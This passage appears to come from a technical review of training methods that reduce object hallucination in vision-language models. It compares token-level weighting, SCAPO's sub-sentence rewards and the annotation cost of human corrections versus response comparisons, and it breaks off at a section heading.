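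The next table shows hallucination rates with and without each method's token term, for methods whose papers report both. Without this term, TPO is plain DPO trained on the same preference pairs.

| Method | Model | Term removed | Object HalBench, with → without (%) | MMHal-Bench, with → without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | image-dependence bonus | – | 51.0 → 58.3 |
| TPO | LLaVA-1.5-13B | image-dependence bonus | – | 45.8 → 51.0 |
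| TPO | Qwen2-VL-7B | image-dependence bonus | – | 18.8 → 28.1 |
| EMPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | entity weights | 7.2 → 7.5 | 25.6 → 28.1 |
| CHiP | LLaVA-1.6-7B | segment loss | 4.9 → 8.6 | 39.6 → 40.6 |
| Zou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | span loss | 4.3 → 7.0 | – |

TPO's largest effects are on MMHal-Bench, where the differences are seven, five and nine answers out of 96. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all three favor TPO. On AMBER's much larger set of yes-or-no questions, TPO raised F1 over DPO by 2.9 points for the smaller LLaVA and 1.1 for the larger one, but made no difference for Qwen2-VL. Because the bonus rewards reliance on the image across the whole response, these results are better evidence for image-based training than for weighting the right tokens.

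EMPO changes the weights more directly, but removing them made a difference of only about one response on Object HalBench and two or three answers on MMHal-Bench. Removing the image comparison instead raised the rates on the two benchmarks to 10.8% and 34.4%. The cause of the weights' small effect is also unclear, because factors of 0.3 and 0.7 shrink every token's contribution and so also loosen the constraint to stay near the reference model.

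In IC-VCO, removing the token mask lowered the average score over five question-answering benchmarks from 63.35 to 63.10. HallusionBench accounted for most of the drop, while the average AMBER score and the score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, improved without the mask. Removing the anchor losses, which keep the preferred response likely, lowered the average by 2.2 points. The mask's small effect is not surprising, since the unedited words it excludes nearly cancel in a correction pair anyway.

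In Zou and colleagues' results on Object HalBench, 4.3% of responses contained a hallucination with the full method, 7.0% without the span term, 6.6% without the token term and 5.7% without either. Each term alone therefore appeared to make the model worse. The terms may help only together, but random variation between training runs seems more likely to me. Variation large enough to explain this result would also be enough to produce most of the differences in the table.

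CHiP's advantage over DPO also nearly disappeared when Zou and colleagues tested it on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On AMBER, 20.3% of descriptions contained a hallucination with CHiP and 20.5% with DPO, and coverage was nearly the same. On Object HalBench, the rates were 37.2% with CHiP and 38.5% with DPO. DPO barely improved this model, so the model may have had little to learn from the preference pairs under those training settings.

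The tests that come closest to changing only the weights are those for EMPO and IC-VCO, the comparison of DDPO with DPO in RLHF-V, and the removal of OPA-DPO's error and image weights. Weighting did slightly better overall in all of them, so it may have a real benefit of perhaps one or two percentage points. But researchers choose weights that suit their own methods and have less reason to publish ones that don't help. In Gu and colleagues' retest on AMBER, plain DPO even did better. A developer who already has correction pairs therefore loses little by training on them with plain DPO, and can find the changed words by comparing the texts if weighting later proves useful.

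## SCAPO: rewarding each part of a sentence during reinforcement learning

SCAPO, which Long and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a model without corrected responses. The model keeps writing new descriptions during training, and a program rewards or penalizes each sub-sentence by looking up the objects it names in a prepared table. After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, covered 73.2% of the annotated objects on AMBER, up from 64.0%, and its share of false mentions hardly changed. When rewards from the same table applied to whole responses instead, the model described less.

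### The reward rule

The program splits each response into sub-sentences, about six per description, and finds the listed objects in each. With the settings in the paper, a sub-sentence earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any listed object that is absent,} \\ +1 & \text{if all are present and at least one is new,} \\ 0 & \text{if all are present but named earlier,} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no listed object.} \end{cases}$$

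In the general formula, rewards can grow with the number of objects, but the experiments used a cap, so a sub-sentence with three new objects earns no more than a sub-sentence with one. The table applies the rule to response A from the kitchen example, assuming the list includes woman, bread, table, cat, kettle and stove.

| Sub-sentence | Listed objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A woman slices bread at a wooden table, | woman, bread and table, all present | +1 |
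| with two cats asleep on the windowsill behind her. | cat, present | +1 |
| A kettle stands on the stove. | kettle, absent; stove, present | −1 |

The second sub-sentence earns the full reward although there is only one cat, because the rule checks only whether an object is present. The third loses a point although the stove is real, because naming a real object doesn't cancel the penalty for naming a false one. The stove now counts as named, so a later sub-sentence about the stove alone would earn nothing. A later remark about a cozy atmosphere would lose 0.1, as would a true remark about an object that isn't on the list.

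Each token takes the reward of its own sub-sentence. Apart from a small KL penalty, training moves the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{t \in T_j} r_j\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $T_j$ is the set of tokens in sub-sentence $j$ and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. (The paper writes this as a clipped loss, which limits how far a model can move when it reuses old samples. But its settings use each batch for only one update, so the clipping has no effect.) Training thus makes the first two sub-sentences more likely and the third less likely. Within the third, "stove" gets the same push down as "kettle".

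### The model's own samples supply the alternatives

Like the marks in M-HalDetect, SCAPO's penalties mark "kettle" as wrong without identifying the object on the stove as a saucepan, but SCAPO keeps sampling new descriptions from the model. The model writes eight descriptions of an image at a time. If one mentions a kettle and another a saucepan, training penalizes the first and, if saucepans are on the list, rewards the second. If the probability taken from "kettle" goes to "teapot", later descriptions will mention a teapot, and the program will penalize that too. This still works only if the model sometimes writes the right word by itself.

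Long and colleagues trained for 312 steps, with eight descriptions of each of 128 images per step. That makes about 320,000 descriptions, or roughly two million sub-sentences. Having people or a large AI model judge that many would be expensive, but looking them up costs almost nothing once the table exists.

### 800,000 entries, most of them absences

The table, called DOPA (dense object presence and absence), has an entry for every combination of 5,000 images from COCO's training set and 160 object labels. COCO's own 80 labels would leave many true statements unrewarded. In the base model's descriptions, the program could check 5.1 objects per response with DOPA and 2.7 with COCO.

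Long and colleagues took the labels from objects that the model often mentioned in its own descriptions. GPT-5.5 grouped the names, and people refined the groups and linked 894 words and phrases to the 160 labels. Another AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, then judged whether each object was visible in each image. Where its judgments were unreliable, the researchers wrote more detailed instructions, such as how to tell a chair from a bench. People checked 30 random entries for each label. If they found an error, the researchers revised the instructions, repeated the annotation and drew a new sample.

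This means people checked at least 4,800 entries, or 0.6% of the table. If 5% of a label's entries were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no error about a fifth of the time. The check is even weaker for rare objects. Nearly half of the labels are present in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, and for an object in 100 images, more than half of such samples would contain no image that shows it. Those samples could not measure how often the judge overlooks the object.

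Overlooked objects matter because the model loses a full point for correctly mentioning one. They are probably the more common kind of error, since the judge was instructed to mark an object as absent when in doubt. Training on such entries would teach the model to leave out small or half-hidden objects.

### What the caption score measures

To combine accuracy and coverage, Long and colleagues define a caption score. With $H$ as the share of mentioned objects that are false, counting each object once per response, and $C$ as coverage, the score is their harmonic mean:

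$$\text{caption score} = \frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}.$$

The table gives this score as a percentage for versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training data for DPO, mDPO and OPA-DPO came from the model's own responses, which Qwen3.6-27B annotated. GRPO is reinforcement learning with one reward per response, here based on DOPA.

| Training | AMBER | COCO, original labels | COCO, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
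| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 66.5 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

On AMBER, the score mostly measures coverage. Before training, 4.9% of the objects the model mentioned were false, and it mentioned 64.0% of the annotated objects. Removing every false mention would have raised its score only to 78.0. SCAPO reached 82.8 by raising coverage to 73.2%, with 4.8% of mentions still false. The low scores of GRPO and OPA-DPO also suggest lost coverage. If neither model hallucinated more than the base model, coverage was about 54 or 55% for GRPO and about 51 to 53% for OPA-DPO.

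SCAPO did reduce hallucination on other tests. On COCO images with DOPA labels, the share of false mentions fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. The images were new, but the model had trained on the same 160 labels. On MMHal-Bench, the number of answers with a hallucination fell from 38 to 32 out of 96, which could be due to chance. The visual encoder stayed frozen, so the model improved by better using the visual information it already had.

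AMBER's yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence for SCAPO than the published comparison suggests. The SCAPO model's accuracy was 87.4% and the base model's was 83.9%, but the SCAPO model wrote a description of the image before answering and used it to answer. When the base model did the same, its accuracy was 86.9%. DPO, which did fairly well on captions, lowered accuracy on these questions to 71.8%.

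### Why response-level penalties made the model say less

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each a single reward $r_g$. It then standardizes the rewards within the group:

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage $A_g$.

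Suppose a group contains only response A, in which one of seven mentions is false, and the response "A woman slices bread", which has no errors. If the reward only penalizes the hallucination rate, response A gets an advantage of −1 and the short response gets +1. Training then makes everything in response A less likely, including the sleeping cat and the wooden table, and makes stopping after "bread" more likely.

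Long and colleagues saw this when they trained with such a penalty. The share of false mentions fell to 4%, but coverage also fell sharply. In a separate test, an AI judge counted the individual facts in detailed descriptions. It found an average of 41.6 for the base model, 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SCAPO kept about as many facts as the base model, which is good evidence that it did not simply make descriptions emptier.

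The reward contributes to this problem as much as the credit assignment does. If the reward only penalizes hallucinations, the highest-scoring description names almost nothing, however precisely training assigns credit. When the researchers instead rewarded each response with its caption score, coverage rose, but the share of false mentions also rose, to 17%. The caption score can explain part of this, because at the base model's values on DOPA labels, adding a point of coverage raises the score three times as much as removing a point of false mentions, so a model can raise its score by guessing.

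SCAPO changes both the reward and the level at which it applies. Giving GRPO the average of SCAPO's sub-sentence rewards for each response would help separate the effects of these two changes, but Long and colleagues don't report such a run. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *SD-GRPO*, although they did not measure hallucination. They had Qwen3-VL models describe three to seven unrelated photographs in one response. Both training methods scored each description separately, but one averaged the scores into a single reward, while the other rewarded each description by its own score. Separate rewards brought the descriptions closer to human-written ones in every setting. Averaged rewards gave similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.37, and separate rewards raised these by 0.012 to 0.028.

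Averaging hurts because it makes the signal noisy. If a response has six parts with independent rewards of equal variance, the average reward has a correlation $\kappa$ of $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, with the reward of any one part. Kim and colleagues show that the difference between the shared advantage and a part's own advantage has a variance of $2(1-\kappa)$. In this example, that is 1.18, slightly more than the variance of the part's own advantage, which is 1.

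### Finer credit was not always better

Long and colleagues also tried assigning credit to individual objects. Training was unstable, and false mentions rose along with coverage. They conclude that rewarding single objects breaks up the meaning of a sentence. For instance, if training penalizes only "kettle" and not the words leading up to it, the model still has to put some object there.

Guessing may also play a part. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to there being a clock on the wall. If each true object gets a reward of +1 and each false one gets −1, adding "and a clock" raises the expected reward by 0.2, so the model gains by guessing. Under SCAPO, adding the clock to a sub-sentence that would otherwise get +1 lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.2, though the model can still gain by guessing in a separate sub-sentence.

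The evidence on all three levels of credit consists of training curves, without repeated runs or final benchmark scores for the object-level version. It supports assigning credit to sub-sentences rather than to the alternatives tested, but it doesn't show that sub-sentences are the best unit in general.

Sub-sentences may sometimes be too small a unit for assigning credit. When Kim and colleagues trained models to caption scientific figures, whose parts depend on one another, an equal blend of part-level and whole-response advantages worked better than either alone. For short answers to questions about charts, part-level credit had mixed results. The parts of an ordinary description also depend on one another, since earlier words can lead a model into a later error. SCAPO assigns credit separately to each sub-sentence, so it never penalizes words in one sub-sentence for an error they led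 to in another. A blend might help there too, but nobody seems to have tried it with SCAPO.

### Older data and methods on newer models

Other tests from 2026 suggest that corrections made for older models help newer ones much less. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models with plain DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports results from training with a difficulty-aware variant of DPO on 50,000 examples from another preference dataset. The table shows AMBER results before and after training.

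| Model | Training | False mentions (%) | Responses with an error (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V corrections | 7.8 → 6.4 | 36.4 → 34.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RLHF-V corrections | 6.8 → 6.8 | 39.1 → 39.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RLHF-V corrections | 5.4 → 4.2 | 29.0 → 29.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DA-DPO | 7.5 → 6.5 | 48.8 → 42.3 | 68.0 → 57.6 |

The two papers measured different rates for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, so only the changes within a row are comparable. RLHF-V's corrections had no effect on that model's results on this test. In the larger Qwen model, they reduced false mentions but not the share of responses with an error. Zhang and colleagues got a better result from pairs the model made by describing clear and degraded versions of the same image. With these pairs, 24.9% of the larger model's responses contained an error. Like SCAPO,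 this approach uses the model's own text and needs no human corrections.

DA-DPO reduced hallucination on every measure in the table but lowered coverage by more than 10 points. The model's caption score, calculated from these figures, fell from about 78 to 71. The score also fell slightly, from 66.3 to 65.4, when Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on HSA-DPO's released pairs with plain DPO.

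### Which objects disappear after preference training

Lee's study from November 2026 found that the real objects missing after training were mostly those that the base model had mentioned late. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR dropped 3 to 7% of the real objects from the first third of the base model's list for an image, but 36 to 51% of those from the last third. False objects also tend to come late, so training may have taught these models to avoid late mentions in general.

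Lee also stopped the base model early to match the three trained models' word counts instead of their coverage. This reproduced at most 22% of their reduction in false mentions on COCO, far less than matching coverage did. The trained models kept returning to objects they had already named, and SCAPO gives no reward for doing so.

Lee also tried to put the missing objects back. If the base model had confidently named an object that the trained model left out, a program added a sentence saying the object was there. On a second set of 500 images, this raised CHAIR-DPO's coverage from 64.6% to 79.5%, close to the base model's 80.1%. But the share of false objects, counting each object once per caption, rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, compared with 26.9% for the base model. Most of the reduction in false objects was therefore lost when coverage returned nearly to the base model's level.

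SCAPO's coverage on AMBER rose, so stopping early cannot explain its result there. Its rule also rewards models for naming verified objects, which Lee recommends for future training. But Lee did not test SCAPO, and none of the four models in the study had trained on human corrections. Lee left out OPA-DPO for a technical reason. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about span-level corrections, though HSA-DPO and OPA-DPO showed similar losses of coverage in their own tests.

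### The model learns to name what is on the list

SCAPO's main limitation shows up when the list changes. Long and colleagues repeated the training with COCO's 80 labels in place of DOPA's 160.

| Coverage measured on | Before training (%) | Trained with COCO labels (%) | Trained with DOPA labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images, COCO labels | 64.3 | 78.8 | 73.7 |
| COCO images, DOPA labels | 50.5 | 52.0 | 69.6 |
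| AMBER | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.2 |

With COCO labels, the model learned to name many more of the objects on that list but hardly any others. Training with the longer list generalized better to AMBER, though some of AMBER's objects probably also appear in DOPA. A developer training a model to describe medical scans or machine parts would presumably need a new table for them. Even then, the reward would cover only which objects are present, not their number, color or position.

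SCAPO did little harm to the model's other abilities. Six of seven scores on general tests stayed level or rose slightly. By contrast, Fazli and colleagues found that methods that change only how a model picks tokens often lowered scores on such tests.

The comparison with other methods uses only one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Long and colleagues also applied SCAPO to the newer Qwen3-VL, where it raised the caption score on AMBER from 76.0 to 78.8. That is less than half the gain on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, perhaps partly because the labels were based on what the older model tended to mention.

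## Corrections and whole-response comparisons: gains for a given amount of annotation

Correcting one response takes a person about as long as making two to six whole-response comparisons. Corrections therefore save annotation time only if each one improves the model as much as several comparisons would. The closest tests gave conflicting results. On one model, about 6,000 AI-made correction pairs reduced hallucination much more than 80,000 AI comparisons. On another model, AI comparisons of the model's own responses beat human corrections of other models' responses.

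### Four ways to count annotation

Dataset size can mean the number of responses labeled, the number of spans corrected, the time annotators spent or their pay. RLHF-V's 1,400 responses contain about 3,700 corrected spans in roughly 90,000 words, and annotators had to check all of it against the images. Yu and colleagues don't report the hours or the cost.

Three annotation times from other projects suggest the possible range. The HSA-DPO paper estimates that human annotation of one pair takes 20 seconds or more. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that detailed feedback on one text-only answer took about 6 minutes. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured mean of 711 seconds for people correcting image descriptions. The table applies each time to RLHF-V's 1,400 responses, at the $16.50 an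 hour that Wu and colleagues paid.

| Time per response | Hours for 1,400 responses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8 | $130 |
| 6 minutes | 140 | $2,310 |
| 711 seconds | 277 | $4,560 |

The highest estimate is about 36 times the lowest, so the number of responses alone is a poor measure of how much annotation a dataset required. The number of spans can also be misleading, because several corrected spans may be one mistake. The onPanda paper notes that an error often recurs within a response, and someone editing the text has to fix every occurrence.

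### How many comparisons one correction costs

Wu and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback from the same workers. For detailed feedback, a worker marked the irrelevant, false and missing parts of one answer and rewrote the answer to fix them. For comparisons, a worker judged all six possible pairs of four answers to a question. Each task took about 6 minutes per question and paid $1.65, so one corrected answer cost as much as six comparisons. Workers agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better, although they seldom marked exactly the same words.

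The onPanda study gives a similar ratio for image descriptions. Three annotators rotated through three methods on 21 prompts, and no annotator saw the same prompt twice.

| Task | Median time (s) | Mean time (s) | Preference pairs per prompt | Prompts with an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank four responses | 336 | 684 | 6 | 11 of 21 |
| Edit one response | 681 | 711 | 0.95 | 21 of 21 |
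| Correct a token and let the model continue | 330 | 516 | 7.43 | 21 of 21 |

The mean matters more for the total time needed to annotate a dataset, and on average ranking four responses took almost as long as editing one. A ranking of four yields six pairs, so one correction again takes about as long as six comparisons.

But those six pairs share the same four responses, so they contain less information than six separate comparisons. A separate comparison requires reading two new responses. If that takes half as long as ranking four, one correction takes only about as long as two comparisons. Actual prices suggest a ratio closer to six, since the $1.65 for detailed feedback is 5.5 times the 30 cents paid for a comparison in LLaVA-RLHF. In RLHF-V, 200 corrections did about as well as 2,200 comparisons, a ratio of 11. If that result held up in a larger test, corrections would be cheaper even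 if each one cost six times as much as a comparison.

Comparing responses also can't supply a correct description that the model didn't write, no matter how much annotation is collected. For 10 of the 21 prompts, the annotators judged none of the four responses acceptable, so a ranking could only identify the least bad one.

The third method in the table is meant to keep the benefit of corrections with less annotation work. The annotator finds the first wrong token and either picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely candidates or types one. The program deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. In the kitchen example, an annotator would change "two" to "one" and let the model write the rest, which might no longer mention a kettle.

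The resulting text stays close to on-policy. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the text, was 0.9% above that of the model's ordinary responses, compared with 36% above for responses that people had edited by hand. But the two copies no longer share the words after the correction, so the near-cancellation of those words in the loss, which happens in an ordinary correction pair, is lost. The 7.43 pairs per prompt also overlap heavily, because they come from successive versions of one response.

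Yang and colleagues developed onPanda and compared it with two other annotation programs, so part of the time difference may come from the software. They have not yet tested whether training on this data reduces hallucination.

### HSA-DPO's estimates for 16,000 pairs

Xiao and colleagues estimated what 16,000 preference pairs would cost from three sources. The last column divides their totals by 16,000.

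| Source | Time per pair | Total cost | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 seconds or more | $4,800 | 30 cents |
| GPT-4V | 8 seconds | $1,600 | 10 cents |
| HSA-DPO's detector and rewriter | 5 seconds, after 5.7 hours of training | $600 | 3.75 cents |

Twenty seconds is too short to correct a paragraph. Reading one of RLHF-V's 64-word responses at 240 words a minute takes 16 seconds, which leaves 4 seconds to check it against the image and rewrite two or three spans.

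Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had ten people, most of them students of translation or interpreting, mark or correct machine translations from English to German. Even for single sentences, correcting took about five times as long as marking errors, and 42 seconds longer on average, which implies about 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting.

Professional annotators don't seem to be fast enough either. At StepFun, the company behind onPanda, the median image task took 99 seconds, even though about half of the accepted responses needed no correction. The mean, calculated from the total hours, was about 500 seconds.

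The human estimate may describe choosing between two responses rather than correcting one. Its price of 30 cents is what LLaVA-RLHF paid for a comparison, and it would be generous pay for 20 seconds of work, at $54 an hour. With the time and pay that Wu and colleagues report, correcting 16,000 responses would take 1,600 hours and cost $26,400. Using AI instead of human correctors therefore probably saves more than Xiao and colleagues suggest.

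But their own pipeline may cost more than the estimate. At 10 cents each, the 6,000 responses that GPT-4 and GPT-4V labeled to train the detector would cost exactly $600. If that is where the figure comes from, it leaves out the computing needed to run the detector and the rewriter. The $600 would also be mostly a fixed cost, so another 16,000 pairs would require only more computing.

### The systems side by side

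Published comparisons of these systems often count different things as data. The results table in Yang and colleagues' OPA-DPO paper lists LLaVA-RLHF with 122,000 examples. According to the appendix of RLHF-V, that figure counts the ordinary instruction examples used for fine-tuning, and there were 10,000 human comparisons. The figure of 16,000 for RLAIF-V appears to count prompts. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 4,000 prompts in each of four rounds and kept up to two pairs per prompt.

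The next table uses the more relevant counts where possible. "Errors" is the share of AMBER responses that contain a hallucination.

| Base model | System | Feedback | Amount | Errors (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | – | – | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| | HALVA | AI inserts errors | 21,500 pairs | 32.2 | 53.0 |
| | mDPO | GPT-4V compares responses | 10,000 pairs | 24.5 | 52.4 |
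| | RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT compares the model's own responses | 16,000 prompts | 16.2 | 50.4 |
| | OPA-DPO without the first fine-tuning | GPT-4V corrects responses | 4,800 responses | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| | OPA-DPO | GPT-4V corrects responses | 4,800 responses | 11.6 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | – | – | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| | HSA-DPO | AI detects and rewrites errors | 8,000 pairs | 13.4 | 47.3 |
| | OPA-DPO | GPT-4V corrects responses | 4,800 responses | 12.8 | 48.3 |
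| Muffin | RLHF-V | People correct responses | 1,400 responses | 25.1 | 46.1 |
| Earlier LLaVA, 7B | LLaVA-RLHF | People compare responses | 10,000 pairs | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | None | – | – | 31.0 | 53.2 |
| | Silkie | GPT-4V compares responses | 80,000 pairs | 29.0 | 55.8 |
| | Plain DPO on HSA-DPO's type of pairs | AI detects and rewrites errors | 6,000 pairs | 19.7 | 53.2 |

M-HalDetect and SCAPO don't fit in this table. M-HalDetect used InstructBLIP and counted false words, while SCAPO's feedback comes from a lookup table instead of labels on responses.

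Most pairs of rows don't allow a fair comparison. The only two systems in the table that use human feedback, RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF, have different base models. Yang and colleagues list RLHF-V under LLaVA-1.5-13B, although it was built on Muffin. The starting rates are also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues give untrained LLaVA-1.5 an error rate of 36.4% and a coverage of 51.0%, the same figures Sarkar and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter version. HSA-DPO was built on the larger version, so its improvement may look bigger than it was.

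Results for the same model can differ between laboratories. The 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model hallucinated in 10.5% of responses on Object HalBench in its developers' tests and in 16.0% when Yang and colleagues retested it.

The two trained versions of Qwen-VL-Chat provide one of the fairer tests, because they started from the same model and HSA-DPO reports their results side by side. The error rate fell by 11.3 points after training on 6,000 correction pairs, compared with 2 points after training on 80,000 whole-response comparisons. Coverage didn't fall, so the model trained on corrections wasn't simply naming fewer of the annotated objects. It also had a lower error rate on Object HalBench, at 14.3% against 25.3% for the model trained on comparisons.

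Even this test favors the corrections in two ways. The corrections were made to Qwen-VL-Chat's own responses, while the comparisons used responses from 12 models. The corrections also targeted only hallucination, whereas the comparisons were meant to improve helpfulness as well. The result shows that a small, focused dataset can beat a large, general one, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from correcting spans rather than comparing whole responses.

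### RLAIF-V, the strongest case for comparisons

RLAIF-V trains on whole-response comparisons and needs no human annotation. The model being trained writes several responses to the same prompt under the same settings. A language model splits each response into separate claims and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a kettle on the stove?" LLaVA-NeXT, a larger vision-language model, answers the questions. In each pair of responses, the one with fewer false claims is preferred, and RLAIF-V trains the model on these pairs with plain DPO. After each round, the updated model writes new responses.

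This approach reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rate on AMBER to 16.2%, compared with 22.6% when the 4,800 corrections were used without OPA-DPO's first fine-tuning. The difference is about 3.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. Coverage was also higher, at 50.4% compared with 48.0%.

The two differed in more than the kind of feedback. RLAIF-V used a different judge and over three times as many prompts, and it refreshed its responses three times, while the corrections all came from one round. With the first fine-tuning, the corrections did better, with a hallucination rate of 11.6%, and even 2,400 of them brought the rate down to 15.1%.

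That result doesn't clearly favor corrections either, because OPA-DPO also trained on the preferred responses in RLAIF-V's dataset and so used both kinds of feedback. OPA-DPO's lower coverage also offsets its gain. The caption score, which combines accuracy and coverage, works out to about 66 for both the untrained model and RLAIF-V, and 64 for OPA-DPO.

Yu and colleagues also compared RLAIF-V with human corrections. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three kinds of pairs, all using the same prompts from the enlarged RLHF-V dataset.

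| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench errors (%) | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 54.5 | 77.7 |
| Human correction | The original response, by another model | 28.5 | 84.6 |
| The model's own, with fewer false claims | The model's own, with more false claims | 10.1 | 86.1 |
| Human correction of another model's response | The model's own | 25.7 | 83.0 |

On 300 images, an 18-point gap between the human corrections and the model's own responses is far too large to be due to chance. This is the strongest result against the idea that corrections need less annotation, because the comparisons that performed better required no human work.

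But none of the corrected responses came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Muffin generated 39% of them, the original LLaVA 29% and three other models the rest, so the experiment changed both the kind of feedback and the source of the text. In the last row, the rejected responses are still LLaVA-1.5-7B's own and only the preferred ones are replaced. Most of the advantage disappears, which suggests that it matters a great deal which model generated the text.

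Yang and colleagues' results help separate the two effects, because GPT-4V corrected the model's own responses. Without the first fine-tuning, the error rate on Object HalBench was 23.0%, compared with 16.0% for RLAIF-V in the same laboratory. This gap is 7 points instead of 18, although RLAIF-V had more prompts. Amirloo and colleagues found almost no gap on LLaVA-1.6-7B. Much of RLAIF-V's advantage over human corrections therefore seems to come from using the model's own text.

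The two kinds of feedback can also be combined. When Yu and colleagues added RLHF-V's human corrections to RLAIF-V's data, hallucination fell further, though some of that drop could be due to having more data.

Collecting the data for RLAIF-V took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or about a minute and a half of GPU time per prompt, and training took another six hours. A developer with a reliable AI judge can make more comparisons by using more GPU time, without hiring anyone.

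### Is it enough to count the errors?

RLAIF-V trains on whole-response labels but produces them by checking individual claims. When LLaVA-NeXT gave each response an overall score, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting preferences, compared with 96.7% when it checked claims. Training on the overall scores lowered the error rate on Object HalBench only from 54.5% to 53.1%, while training on the claim-based labels lowered it to 20.6%.

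The loss did not use information about which claims were false. Finding the errors helped because it made the preference labels more accurate. Span-level annotation may therefore provide some of its benefit even when the loss does not use the spans.

Kreutzer and colleagues found something similar in translation. They fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 corrected or marked sentences and compared its output with human reference translations. They used BLEU and METEOR, which measure similarity to the reference (higher is better), and TER, which measures how much editing the output needs to match the reference (lower is better).

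| Training data | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| All marks | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, from the corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| One score per sentence, from the marks | 24.5 | 57.6 | 43.8 |

Kreutzer and colleagues found that correcting a fifth of the sentences took about as much work as marking all of them. At equal effort, marks were better on two measures and tied on the third. A plot of quality against annotation time showed that marks were more efficient from about 5.5 hours upward.

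Replacing the detailed corrections with one score for each sentence did not lower results on any measure, and replacing the marks this way lowered them only slightly. This suggests that information about an error's location added little, at least in single sentences. But the best result was only 0.7 BLEU points above the result with no training, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The authors also suspect that scoring against the reference translations undervalues the corrections. Location should matter more in a paragraph about an image, where one false phrase may appear among several true sentences.

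Wu and colleagues showed that where feedback is given within a response can matter. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity scorer as the reward. One version got a single reward at the end of each response. The other got a reward after every sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the score. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with per-sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text. Both versions used the same scorer, so the gain came from better credit assignment. The experiment involved no annotators, so the result concerns the efficiency of training, not of annotation.

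Corrections can also include needless rewrites, a problem that marking largely avoids. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and they often rewrote translations that were already adequate. If annotators do the same with image descriptions, training on some correction pairs will penalize true statements for their wording. Clear instructions to leave correct text alone would help, but they might not remove the habit.

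### Can a detector make correction faster?

A program that highlights likely errors could save annotators some searching. One participant in the onPanda study felt that shading improbable tokens sped up the work, but the study did not measure that effect separately. Such shading would miss errors in tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

Detectors can be trained without errors marked by humans. Yang and colleagues note in the onPanda paper that TLDR, a reward model that labels individual tokens, learned from errors inserted into text. *ViGoR* (2024) uses ordinary object detectors to score descriptions automatically. These detectors are good at telling whether an object is present but much worse at finding other kinds of error, so the system still needs human preferences.

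A detector can save only the time annotators spend finding errors. In the translation study, marking errors took a fifth as long as correcting them. If finding errors takes equally long in both tasks, even a perfect detector would save at most 20% of the correction time. The possible saving is probably larger for images, where annotators have to check each claim against the picture. Suggested replacements could also save time. In StepFun's image work, annotators picked about three-quarters of their corrections from the model's own candidates and typed the rest.

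AI models still don't match human annotators well on the full task of finding and correcting errors. In a test on StepFun's data, a model had to find and correct the first error in a response, or accept the response if it had none. GPT-6 found the same first error as the human annotator in 24% of the faulty responses and made the same correction in 16%. These figures are less bad than they look, because human annotators agreed on the exact position only 31% of the time on a separate set of 21 prompts. The more serious problem is that GPT-6 accepted only 17% of the responses that people had judged good, so an annotator using it to detect errors would spend much of the time rejecting unnecessary changes.

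### An equal-budget experiment

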